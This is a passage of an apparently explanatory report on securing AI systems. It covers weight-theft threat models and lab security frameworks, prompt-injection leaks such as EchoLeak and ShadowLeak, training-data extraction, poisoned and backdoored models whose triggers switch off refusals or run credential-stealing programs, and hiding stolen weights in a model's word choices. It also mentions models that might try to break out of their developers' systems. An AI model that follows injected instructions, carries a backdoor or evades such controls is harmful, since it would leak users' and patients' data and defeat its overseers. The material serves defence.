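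Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. At ISL3 the compartments are formal and cause noticeable friction. At ISL4 a company restricts travel and remote work, and at ISL5 it may have to provide living quarters on site. Experts from the intelligence world mostly considered strict physical measures essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

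A company may choose different levels of protection for its model weights and its research secrets. RAND gives the example of SL4 for weights and ISL2 for secrets, which would suit a company whose weights are more likely to be targeted. A company that puts its secrets first should still protect its weights, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods used to create them.

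### What three developers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each test their models for dangerous abilities and expect to protect a model more strongly if it reaches a capability threshold. They differ in which attackers they plan to stop and in how firmly they commit themselves.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

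| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its current protection, ASL-3, or improve on it | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protection at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
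| Commit serious sabotage, because people rely on it and give it wide access | Report on the model's behaviour and on monitoring | Internal restrictions and monitoring, with no RAND level named |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Ambitious security research, and central records of all critical development work | Security roughly at SL4, plus protection against insiders up to the chief executive |

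Anyone judging Anthropic's security should use the middle column, because the company says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own. The two columns differ most for the most dangerous models.

ASL-3 stands for AI Safety Level 3, a set of safeguards that Anthropic first applied in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the attackers it should stop: politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, and states using broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes:

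- state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with a new kind of attack or by recruiting an employee
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on unknown flaws
- insiders working for a state
- "sophisticated" insiders, even if they work for nobody else

Anthropic defines "sophisticated" insiders by their access instead of their skill. The term covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. A "basic" insider has neither. ASL-3 therefore does not cover the people best placed to copy the weights, although some of Anthropic's safeguards do affect them, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights. RAND's third class includes insiders as senior as a leading member of the research team. ASL-3 thus covers most of the outsiders that SL3 should stop, but not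 all of the insiders, so the two are not equivalent despite sharing the number 3.

Anthropic began excluding sophisticated insiders on May 14, 2025. Before then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It justified the change by arguing that the weapons threat it wanted to prevent involves many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that works on almost any question was more likely than theft to cause this. It added that few employees could steal the model. The argument is reasonable for that threat, but one thief who posted the weights online would also give many people an unguarded model. The argument also does little to address espionage.

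GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under version 3, released in February 2026, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of security goals. It grades its own progress on these goals, but says they are not hard commitments. It still promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

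Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. On the last point, it quoted RAND's view that SL5 was not yet possible. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the older policy was less binding than it seemed, since Anthropic could always revise it and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments. Even so, a promise to pause gives outsiders a clear test that they lack when the company grades its own progress toward a goal.

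The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model with Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, notes that High capability in biology or chemistry triggers security controls, but that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capability.

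OpenAI had to work out a response to Astra at short notice. In August 2026, it strengthened the protection and encryption of its weights, isolated its testing environments and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. It also announced that it would revise the framework.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) recommends a security level for each critical capability. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, the company raised the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. This level addresses nearly the same attackers as SL3. But Google DeepMind allows itself to accept a lower level if its security matches that of similar models elsewhere, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the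 weights outweigh the risks.

None of the three companies currently promises to protect its weights from a determined state. A smaller developer that copies one of these frameworks should also copy its list of excluded attackers and check that it can accept the risk from each one.

### Choosing a level for the invented developer

Suppose the developer has 400 employees, 60 of whom can open the weight file, and its security is at about SL2. Its model is among the best available. After testing, the developer cannot rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. A more capable model is due in 18 months.

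Criminals could sell the weights or demand a ransom, a competitor could use them, and any of the 60 could steal them. All of these attackers are OC3, so SL2 is not enough. States are harder to judge. A leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it spreads them over foreign armies, ministries and industries. The developer should ask whether its model would be among the hundred things that such a state most wants. The present model might not be, but its successor is more likely to be.

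A developer deciding how much security to aim for should count the harm a theft would do to other people as well as its own losses. In an example with invented figures, a developer estimates that a theft would do $200 million in commercial damage, and that moving from SL2 to SL3 would cut the yearly chance of one from 10% to 4%. The move is then worth 6% of $200 million, or $12 million a year. It would cost $23 million a year ($8 million for 20 security staff and $15 million in slower research), so it would not be worthwhile if the developer counted only its own losses.

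On commercial grounds alone, the developer would stay at SL2. But the model might also help someone make a weapon. If a theft had a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that did $20 billion of damage, that would add $200 million to the expected harm of a theft. Avoiding 6% of the combined $400 million is worth $24 million a year, slightly more than SL3 costs. The margin is thin and the inputs are guesses, so the developer should try other values. With most of them, the harm to outsiders, which a company has the least financial reason to count, determines the choice.

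The developer's engineers estimate that SL3 will take a year and SL4 three years, so the next model will arrive 18 months before the defences it probably needs. RAND generally advises finishing one level before investing in the next, but makes an exception for measures that take years. The developer should start on those now, especially changes to its data centres and staff vetting. If SL4 is not finished when the new model is ready, the developer can keep the model at one site with very few users, or delay it.

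Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 to its next leading model before it knew whether the model would need it, partly to practise. OpenAI was less prepared and had to stop work in progress when Astra's test results came in.

**Effect on research speed.** The figure of 20 security staff for a company of 400 is based on Anthropic, which had 5.2% of its employees in security and related roles when it introduced ASL-3. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of how tighter security affects research when it comes late. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Monitoring its models took about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. These measures served mainly to stop models from breaking out rather than to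 prevent theft, so they are only a loose guide to how SL4 would affect research.

The number of people with access to the weights will probably cause the most argument. Some of RAND's experts insisted on limiting access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic. The developer can avoid much of the conflict by having most of its 60 researchers use software that runs the model without letting them copy the weights.

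The developer therefore aims for SL3 within a year and starts the slow parts of SL4 immediately. It chooses ISL2 for research secrets across the company. It reserves ISL3 for the three or four methods that rivals are unlikely to discover soon, because applying ISL3 to everything would slow every team.

### If an equally capable open-weight model exists

Now suppose another company publishes an equally good model. A criminal who wants a model without safeguards can download that one and remove its refusals, so stealing the developer's copy adds almost nothing to the danger. The commercial damage also shrinks, say from $200 million to $40 million, because competitors have a free alternative. Moving to SL3 would then be worth 6% of $40 million, or $2.4 million a year, but would still cost $23 million, so SL2 is enough for the present weights.

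| Asset | Target if the model has no open equal | Target if an equal open-weight model exists |
|---|---|---|
| Present weights | SL3 within a year | SL2 |
| Next model's weights | SL4, starting the slow parts now | The same, unless open models are likely to catch up before the defences are ready |
| The few most valuable research secrets | ISL3 | ISL3, except for methods that the open model reveals |
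| Other research secrets | ISL2 | ISL2 |

The developer has to compare the dangerous ability directly before calling an open model "equally capable", because two models can have the same average score on general tests while only one of them gives useful help with a biological weapon. The developer also has to test the open model as an attacker would use it, with its refusals removed and extra training added. A promised release doesn't count until the weights are available to download.

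One objection to this reasoning is that if every developer sets its security by the least protected model of similar ability, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. Google DeepMind accepts comparison with similar models as a reason to judge its security adequate. Anthropic also allows such arguments, but if one plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, its board and its oversight trust must explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic has also committed to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

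The hypothetical developer can easily adopt a similar rule. The head of security records which open model justified the lower level of protection and which tests showed that the two models were equal. The chief executive signs the decision, and it lapses when the developer trains a stronger model.

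## Data leaks through AI systems and tampered models

Even if nobody steals the weights, data can leak through the model's answers, messages an assistant sends, or stored conversations. Some attackers prefer to change a model rather than copy it, so that it serves their purposes inside someone else's organisation. The hospital group has no weights to steal, but it faces most of these other risks.

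### Training data that a model repeats

A model learns only general patterns from most of its training text. But its weights can store some passages almost word for word, especially those that occur many times, and a user who enters the opening words of such a passage may get the rest.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tested whether GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, would reproduce text from its training data. They had the model write 600,000 passages, used statistical measures to pick out 1,800 that looked memorised, and checked those against the web and, with OpenAI's help, against the training data. The model had copied 604 of the 1,800, and 32 of those copied passages contained contact details such as phone numbers or email addresses. The count of 604 is a minimum, because the researchers examined only a tiny part of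 what GPT-2 could write.

Developers train chat models to answer questions instead of continuing text. This hides memorised passages but doesn't remove them, so the models look safer than they are. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a prompt that made ChatGPT stop responding like a chat assistant, and they recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200 in fees.

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four commercial models. They got about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from xAI's Grok 3, without a jailbreak. They got 96% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after jailbreaking it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%.

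These percentages are a poor guide to the risk to one patient, because a famous novel appears on the web many times, while a discharge letter normally appears in a dataset once. Putting one of the hospital group's records into a prompt also does not add it to the model's weights.

The risk would begin if the group adapted a model using its own records. Suppose it trained one on 50,000 discharge letters, including dozens of nearly identical letters about patients who kept coming back. Those patients' details would be the most likely to appear in the model's answers. The group should remove names and duplicates before training, and restrict the adapted model to people who are allowed to read the letters.

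### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

Prompt injection can expose data that was never in the training set. An assistant is at risk when it can read private data, reads text from strangers, and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A stranger can hide instructions in the text for the assistant to find private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this kind of theft.

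The outward connection is the easiest to overlook. An assistant that cannot send email may still be able to display an image from the internet. To load the image, the user's software requests a web address, and that address can include a patient's name and diagnosis.

Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw that exploits such a connection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft products. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, it retrieves the email along with internal files. It follows the instructions and puts confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software loads the address automatically, which sends the details to the outsider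 without the employee clicking on anything.

Microsoft had defences at several stages, and the researchers got past all of them:

- A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email read like a request to a human colleague.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them.
- The software loaded content only from approved sites, but an approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other sites.

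Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before anyone published the details. Microsoft knew of no attacker who had used the flaw to take customer data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

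*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024, that let a phishing email make the assistant gather data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The victim still had to click the link, and the later EchoLeak attack made the theft automatic. Reddy and Gujral are therefore only partly right to call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from an AI product in commercial service.

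A related attack, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Deep Research itself sent the stolen data, so the victim's employer might see no sign of the theft in its own network records. The attack succeeded in all the researchers' repeated tests.

In 2026, Check Point Research found that ChatGPT had an outward connection OpenAI had not intended, according to *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko* from the Finnish technology site ETN. ChatGPT runs code for each user in a separate, isolated environment, but these environments all had access to one internal service for software packages, where one account could leave information for another to read. An attacker first had to get a hidden task into the victim's session, for example through a shared conversation. When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT also carried out the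 hidden task, read the victim's Gmail and passed the contents back through the shared service. The only sign was a small notice that ChatGPT had used Gmail. OpenAI has since taken the service out of use.

Researchers carried out all of these attacks as demonstrations, so the cases show that the attacks work but not how often criminals use them. The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because a theft that needs no click and bypasses the employer's network leaves little evidence.

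### Conversation logs and exposed databases

Data can also leak from stored copies of users' questions, however the model behaves. When someone on the hospital group's staff asks the assistant about a patient, the group's own software, the cloud host and any company that passes requests between them may each store the question. Each copy sits in an ordinary database that someone can misconfigure or break into.

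In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek was open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret access keys. DeepSeek closed public access after Wiz reported the problem. The exposure came from a basic security mistake, which encrypting the model's weights or training the model better would not have prevented.

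Customers usually can't inspect a supplier's databases, but HD Moore, a researcher at the security company Dragos, found a way to test them for leaks from outside, according to Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers*. Between July and November 2026, Moore sent nearly two million requests to AI services, each containing a unique fake secret such as a password or private web address. If someone later used one of the secrets, Moore could tell which request had leaked.

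Moore found signs of compromise at at least three companies that host models. In several cases, strangers tried the stolen credentials within hours. Some hosts in the United States forwarded requests to other organisations, including some in China. One of the links Moore sent was opened from China 24 days later. Some leaks occurred even with a "zero retention" setting, which should have stopped the service from storing requests and answers.

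The unique secrets make this stronger evidence than a survey of suppliers' policies. They don't always show which company leaked them, since a request may pass through several, and the experiment doesn't measure how often AI services leak in general. But the hospital group has good reason to ask for a list of every company that handles its requests and to check that retention settings are honored. It should also keep passwords and access keys out of prompts, where they serve no medical purpose and could give a thief access to other systems.

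Employees can make further copies of data that no contract covers. Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*).

### Poisoned data and backdoored weights

An attacker can tamper with a model before training, by slipping altered examples into its training data, or afterwards, by changing its weights and distributing the modified model. The aim is often to plant a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a rare phrase, a customer's name or a date.

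Poisoning takes fewer examples than the size of training datasets suggests. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed hardly changed with model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the invented developer's model is far larger than any they tested. Still, the developer can't assume that a huge dataset will make a few poisoned documents harmless.

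Tampering with a finished model is cheap as well. The security company ProjectDiscovery did it in October 2026 and described the result in *How abliterated models can get you pwned*. The company started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on 625 examples of a coding assistant at work. In 125 of them, the researchers added a trigger phrase to the user's request and replaced the correct action with one that ran a program from a web address they controlled. The training took about two and a half hours and cost about $8.

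They then used the model in Codex CLI, an OpenAI tool that lets a model run commands on a programmer's computer. When the trigger appeared, the model fetched the program, which sent the project's stored credentials to the researchers. In tests, the backdoor worked on all 50 requests that contained the trigger, and the model took the correct action on all 50 that did not.

With an even smaller model and a simpler task, 15 altered examples out of 1,500 were enough to set off the backdoor 75% to 98% of the time. The model's accuracy on normal requests stayed at 99% or higher. The weights held only the address of the harmful program, so an attacker could replace the program months later without changing the model again.

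This was an experiment on small models, and nobody has shown that criminals have used this method. But it doesn't seem to be specific to Qwen. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada planted hidden behaviour in five open-weight models with different designs and found it simple and reliable in all of them.

*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker needs to change only a tiny part of a model. Some new models contain a large table of learned values and look up the entries that match the phrase they are processing. A separate set of parameters controls how strongly those entries affect the rest of the calculation. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters, the researchers altered only these controlling parameters, about 33 million or 0.019% of the total. They left the table and the main body of the model as Alibaba had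 published them.

The backdoor switched off the model's refusals. The researchers tested it with requests from two standard collections of harmful prompts and trained a separate altered version of the model for each collection.

| Version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Harmful answers on HarmBench (115 requests) | Harmful answers on AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0% |
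| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Without the trigger, the altered model looked slightly safer than the original on HarmBench, by a single request. It correctly answered 84% of 100 ordinary factual questions, compared with 87% for the original. A buyer who ran these tests would have had no good reason to reject the altered model.

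An attacker can also alter the files that come with a model's weights instead of the weights themselves. A downloaded model usually includes a chat template, a short script that formats each conversation for the model. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes backdoors in such templates. These backdoors are easier to find than altered weights because a programmer can read the template, but few organisations treat it as code that needs a security review.

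Attackers sometimes use a fake model as bait to spread malware. After OpenAI released a model called Privacy Filter in April 2026, someone copied its description to a new page on Hugging Face and added instructions to run a file that installed malware. The page reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, according to PrivacySavvy's *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Delivers Malware, Gets 244K Downloads in Hours*. An advisory quoted on longform.social called the download figure almost certainly inflated, probably to make the page look trustworthy, so a model's popularity is no evidence that it is genuine.

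### Establishing where a model came from

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA for organisations that run open-weight models themselves and so have to supply safeguards that a provider would otherwise run. On tampering, the two companies advise these organisations to "establish provenance before behavior", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Provenance is the record of who made a file and what has happened to it since.

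The reason for this order is that a behavioural test covers only the inputs that the tester tries. If a trigger consists of three words in a fixed order, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible triggers, and a tester who tried 1,000 a second would need about 32 years to get through them. The tester also doesn't know that the trigger has three words, or whether it stays inactive until a certain date. A clean result shows only that the model behaved well in those tests, which both ProjectDiscovery's model and the altered Qwen model could pass.

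A digital signature can show whether a model's files came from their stated publisher unaltered, without any search for triggers. The publisher calculates a short fingerprint of the files and signs it with a secret key. Whoever downloads the files recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. Changing even one parameter produces a different fingerprint. When Fogel and colleagues built such a check for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, it accepted the original and rejected their altered version. The check has to cover every file that affects the model, because their attack would have passed a check of only the table or the main body.

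A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the publisher signed, but not that the publisher was honest or that the training data hadn't been poisoned before signing. Researchers at F5 Labs raise this concern about open-weight models whose makers don't disclose their training data. Provenance at least reduces the problem to whether the organisation trusts a named publisher.

Modified models are harder to trace. Compressing or retraining a model for legitimate reasons changes its fingerprint, so the original signature no longer applies. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) proposes signed records of a model's origin and of each later change, so that a buyer can trace its history. However, Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that companies rarely record how they alter models after download. Cisco's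 tool compares two models to determine whether they share an origin. This can expose a false label, but it cannot distinguish a backdoored copy of Qwen from a legitimate one, because both descend from Qwen.

Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend recording an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk, which puts it in the risk register and gives it an owner. Scanners may eventually help with such models, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research toward building one. Until scanners have a proven record, it is safer to avoid unsigned models for sensitive work.

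Behavioural tests are still necessary after the organisation has identified the model's files. A genuine model can give dangerous advice, and retraining or compression can weaken its safeguards without affecting its ordinary performance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reported that on December 1, 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and tools for such weaknesses developed with Microsoft and other partners. Test results apply only to the exact files tested, which is another reason to identify the files first.

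The hospital group can't calculate a fingerprint for a model it rents. It has to ask its cloud host how the host verified the copy it received, and whether the host will announce any replacement.

### One email through the hospital's assistant

Suppose the hospital group's own staff built its assistant on the rented model. A stranger sends the group's referrals address a message that looks like a letter from a local clinic about a new patient. In one paragraph, the stranger instructs the assistant to collect other patients' details and put them in a web address. The next morning, a booking clerk asks the assistant to summarise the new referrals.

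| Stage | What happens | What could stop or limit the leak | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The email arrives in the referrals mailbox | A filter recognises the hidden instructions and holds the email | Head of IT security |
| 2 | The assistant reads the email in a session that also has access to patient records | The assistant handles outside email in a separate session without that access | Manager of the assistant |
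| 3 | The model treats the stranger's paragraph as an instruction | The model's training leads it to ignore the paragraph | The model's developer |
| 4 | The assistant looks up other patients | The records system releases only the record that the clerk has opened | Head of IT security |
| 5 | The assistant puts their details into a web address in its summary | The assistant's software removes outside links and images from answers | Manager of the assistant |
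| 6 | The clerk's browser loads the address and delivers the details | The network blocks connections to unapproved sites | Head of IT security |
| 7 | The cloud host stores the conversation, including the details | The contract sets a short retention period, and the group checks it | Head of purchasing |

The controls at stages 1 and 3 depend on software recognising malicious text, so some attacks will get through. If each control stops 95% of malicious emails and they fail independently, one email in 400 gets past both. An attacker who sends 1,000 different versions then has about a 92% chance that at least one succeeds. The real odds are probably worse for the hospital, because wording that gets past the filter may well get past the model too.

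Stage 2 is the best place to stop the leak, because no records can then be stolen through the email, however persuasive it is. With this separation, the clerk can no longer ask the assistant to match a referral to the patient's existing record in one step, and has to open the record and make a second request. If the group finds this too slow, it can rely instead on the limit at stage 4, which reduces the possible loss from thousands of records to one.

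Black Book Research's *Black Book Report Warns Hospital AI Adoption Is Outpacing Cybersecurity Controls* (2026), an industry press release, recommends that an AI agent have no broader privileges than the human role it supports. That limit is too broad here, because a booking clerk may need access to any patient's records in the group over a year, and an assistant with the same access could give all of those records to the stranger. David C's rule, that a model reading a stranger's email should have only the stranger's privileges, leads to the separation at stage 2.

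Stage 6 also depends on where the request comes from. If the assistant fetches web pages from the cloud host's servers, as it did from OpenAI's in the ShadowLeak attack, the hospital can't block the request because it never crosses the hospital's network. The host then has to enforce the restriction, and the head of purchasing has to get it into the contract.

The manager of the assistant owns the register entry for this risk, even though other people run most of the controls. If the head of IT security approves a new site at stage 6, or an update to the records system loosens the limit at stage 4, the manager needs to know before the change takes effect.

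## Technical controls

Technical controls include separating the hospital assistant's email from its patient records and encrypting the developer's weight file. The two organisations need different versions of the same safeguards because the developer has one enormous file that hardly anyone needs to copy, while the hospital group's staff open many small records all day.

### Ten controls around a weight file

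Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes ten controls that protect the weights of its models under ASL-3. Anthropic calls them "notable", so the list is probably incomplete, but it is a good starting point for the invented developer. Nine of the controls fall into four groups, and the tenth, monitoring, covers them all.

| Purpose | Control | What it stops | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
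| Limit who can reach the weights | A second employee approves each request for access | One person, or one stolen account, opening the weights alone | Two people working together, or a careless approver |
| | Hardware security keys for logging in | Fake login pages | Malware on a computer whose user has already logged in |
| | Only approved company devices can log in | A thief's own computer, or an employee's home computer | A hijacked company laptop |
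| | Network segmentation, which separates more sensitive systems from less sensitive ones | An attacker moving from a weak system to the servers that hold the weights | The connections that staff need between the two |
| Limit what software can run | Binary allowlisting, which lets employees' devices run only approved programs | Most malware, however it arrives | Harmful use of an approved program |
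| Limit what can leave | Caps on outbound bandwidth | Fast copying over the network | A patient thief, or one with a portable drive |
| | Cloud storage restrictions | Copies in storage outside the company's control | Neglected copies inside it |
| Shorten the life of stolen credentials | Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour | Use of a stolen session days later | Anything the thief does within the hour |
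| | Network source policies, which reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations | Use of stolen credentials from the thief's own machines | An attacker working through a machine inside the company |
| Watch for failures in the rest | Central logs and automatic alerts | Unusual activity continuing unnoticed | Activity that looks normal |

A hardware security key is a small device that proves the user's identity to a website, which can protect an account even if its password is stolen. The key ties each proof to the site's address, so a proof made for a fake page won't work on the real site. A code from a phone is weaker because an employee who types a password into a fake page will often type the code there too.

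Allowlisting is harder to apply in an AI company than in a hospital. A hospital booking clerk uses the same few programs every day, but an AI researcher writes new ones and increasingly has AI agents write them. If the company approves the Python interpreter, the allowlist alone won't control what Python programs do. The company should therefore keep researchers' experiments on separate machines and apply a strict allowlist to the laptops they use for email and browsing.

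Physical attack is one of the six categories of attack that Anthropic expects. None of the ten controls would stop a technician from pulling a drive out of a server, so in a rented data centre the cloud host has to prevent this. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that model weights can be only as secure as the companies that host them. A developer that rents from three hosts should therefore judge its protection by the least secure of them.

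Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, lists the same ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is analysis for security professionals. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of them from the public version and did not identify the six, so a developer that copies the list will not learn where Anthropic found the controls lacking. The August report also gives reasons to expect security work to get harder: new computing capacity comes from suppliers with uneven security, attackers' abilities are growing faster than defences, and stealing weights becomes more attractive as developers close easier ways to copy a model.

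Anthropic's practice changed between the two reports, though the list stayed the same. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a programme that began in April. The company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, and it reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating.

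Blocking data transfers by default is stronger than limiting their speed, because a thief then needs an approved route to move any data. Anthropic chose this approach partly because its own models might now try to break out of its systems. The August report therefore lists weight security among the measures that can block a misbehaving model.

### Two terabytes through a narrow connection

A cap on outbound bandwidth limits how much data can leave a protected network each second. The hypothetical developer's weight file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for an office connection, and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

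The cap gives the developer time to notice a theft. A thief who could have finished overnight now has to stay hidden for six months, while the logs record the transfer every day. Someone has to check those logs, because without monitoring the cap only delays the loss.

A thief could steal the model faster by compressing it first. At 4.5 bits per parameter, the rate at which Moonshot publishes Kimi K3, the developer's model would shrink to about 0.56 terabytes, and the thief could transfer it out in 52 days instead of 185. The compressed copy would perform somewhat worse but may still be good enough for the thief's purposes.

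A thief can shorten the theft further by using several connections. If the developer caps each connection at 1 megabit per second, a thief who opens ten can take the compressed copy in about five days. The developer should therefore cap the total traffic leaving the protected network, including seemingly harmless traffic such as software updates and error reports.

The hardest problem is that a busy service has to send a lot of traffic. Suppose 5,000 people use the developer's model at once and each receives 100 tokens per second. At four characters per token, the answers alone come to 16 megabits per second. A cap of 1 megabit per second would shut the service down, so the developer sets it at 20, which leaves a thief 4 megabits per second.

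| Route | Speed available to the thief | Full file | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped office connection | 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 75 minutes |
| One capped connection | 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 52 days |
| Ten connections, each with its own cap | 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 5 days |
| Spare capacity on the busy service | 4 megabits per second | 46 days | 13 days |

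When few customers are online, such as at three in the morning, the same cap leaves the thief much more than 4 megabits. Lowering the cap as the number of customers falls would remove most of that extra capacity.

A developer also sometimes has to send out the whole file. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, and 1 megabit per second is too slow to deliver a file of this size to such hosts. The delivery route therefore needs an exemption from the cap, and an attacker who gains control of the route avoids the cap too. The hypothetical developer should open the route only for a scheduled delivery, to a fixed destination, after two people have approved it.

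The cap works better with short sessions. In one hour at 1 gigabit per second, a thief with a stolen session can move 450 gigabytes, which is most of the compressed copy. At 1 megabit per second, the thief can move less than a thousandth of the copy in that time. Forcing a new login helps only if it also ends the transfers that the old session started.

A bandwidth cap does not protect research secrets. Even at 1 megabit per second, a page of about 3,000 characters describing a training method can be copied out in a fortieth of a second.

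### Weights hidden in the model's answers

An attacker who controls the machine that runs the model can steal the weights by hiding them in the model's answers. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software then picks one of the likely tokens at random. The attacker can instead choose tokens that encode the weights. For example, where "big" and "large" fit equally well, "big" might stand for 0 and "large" for 1. The answer still reads normally, and the traffic is no heavier than usual.

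If the attacker hides one bit in every token of the busy service described above, sending out the compressed copy at 500,000 tokens per second would take 104 days. The attacker also has to collect the answers. An attacker who sees only 1% of them, for example through a set of paid accounts, would need more than 28 years.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a defence that verifies a language model's output. A second, trusted machine repeats the model's calculation with the same random numbers and checks whether it would have picked the same tokens. The check has to allow small differences, because chips round numbers slightly differently and even uncompromised machines sometimes produce different tokens. An attacker can hide data only within that tolerance. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of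 the original amount, with a false alarm rate of 0.01%. That slows the theft more than 200-fold, so in the invented developer's case it would take at least 57 years instead of 104 days.

The researchers tested models of 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the hypothetical developer's. The check also works only if the attacker can't take control of the checking machine, because an attacker who controls both machines can approve the altered answers.

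### Encryption while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects a weight file stored on a disk or crossing a network. To run the model, however, a computer has to decrypt the weights into its memory, where an administrator or intruder with enough control of the machine can copy them. Encryption in use, also called confidential computing, removes much of this risk. The processor keeps a chosen program's memory encrypted and decrypts it only inside the chip, so even the people who run the machine cannot read it.

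The developer needs to verify that a remote machine works this way before sending it a decryption key. Hardware attestation provides the evidence. The chip computes a cryptographic hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key whose authenticity the manufacturer certifies.

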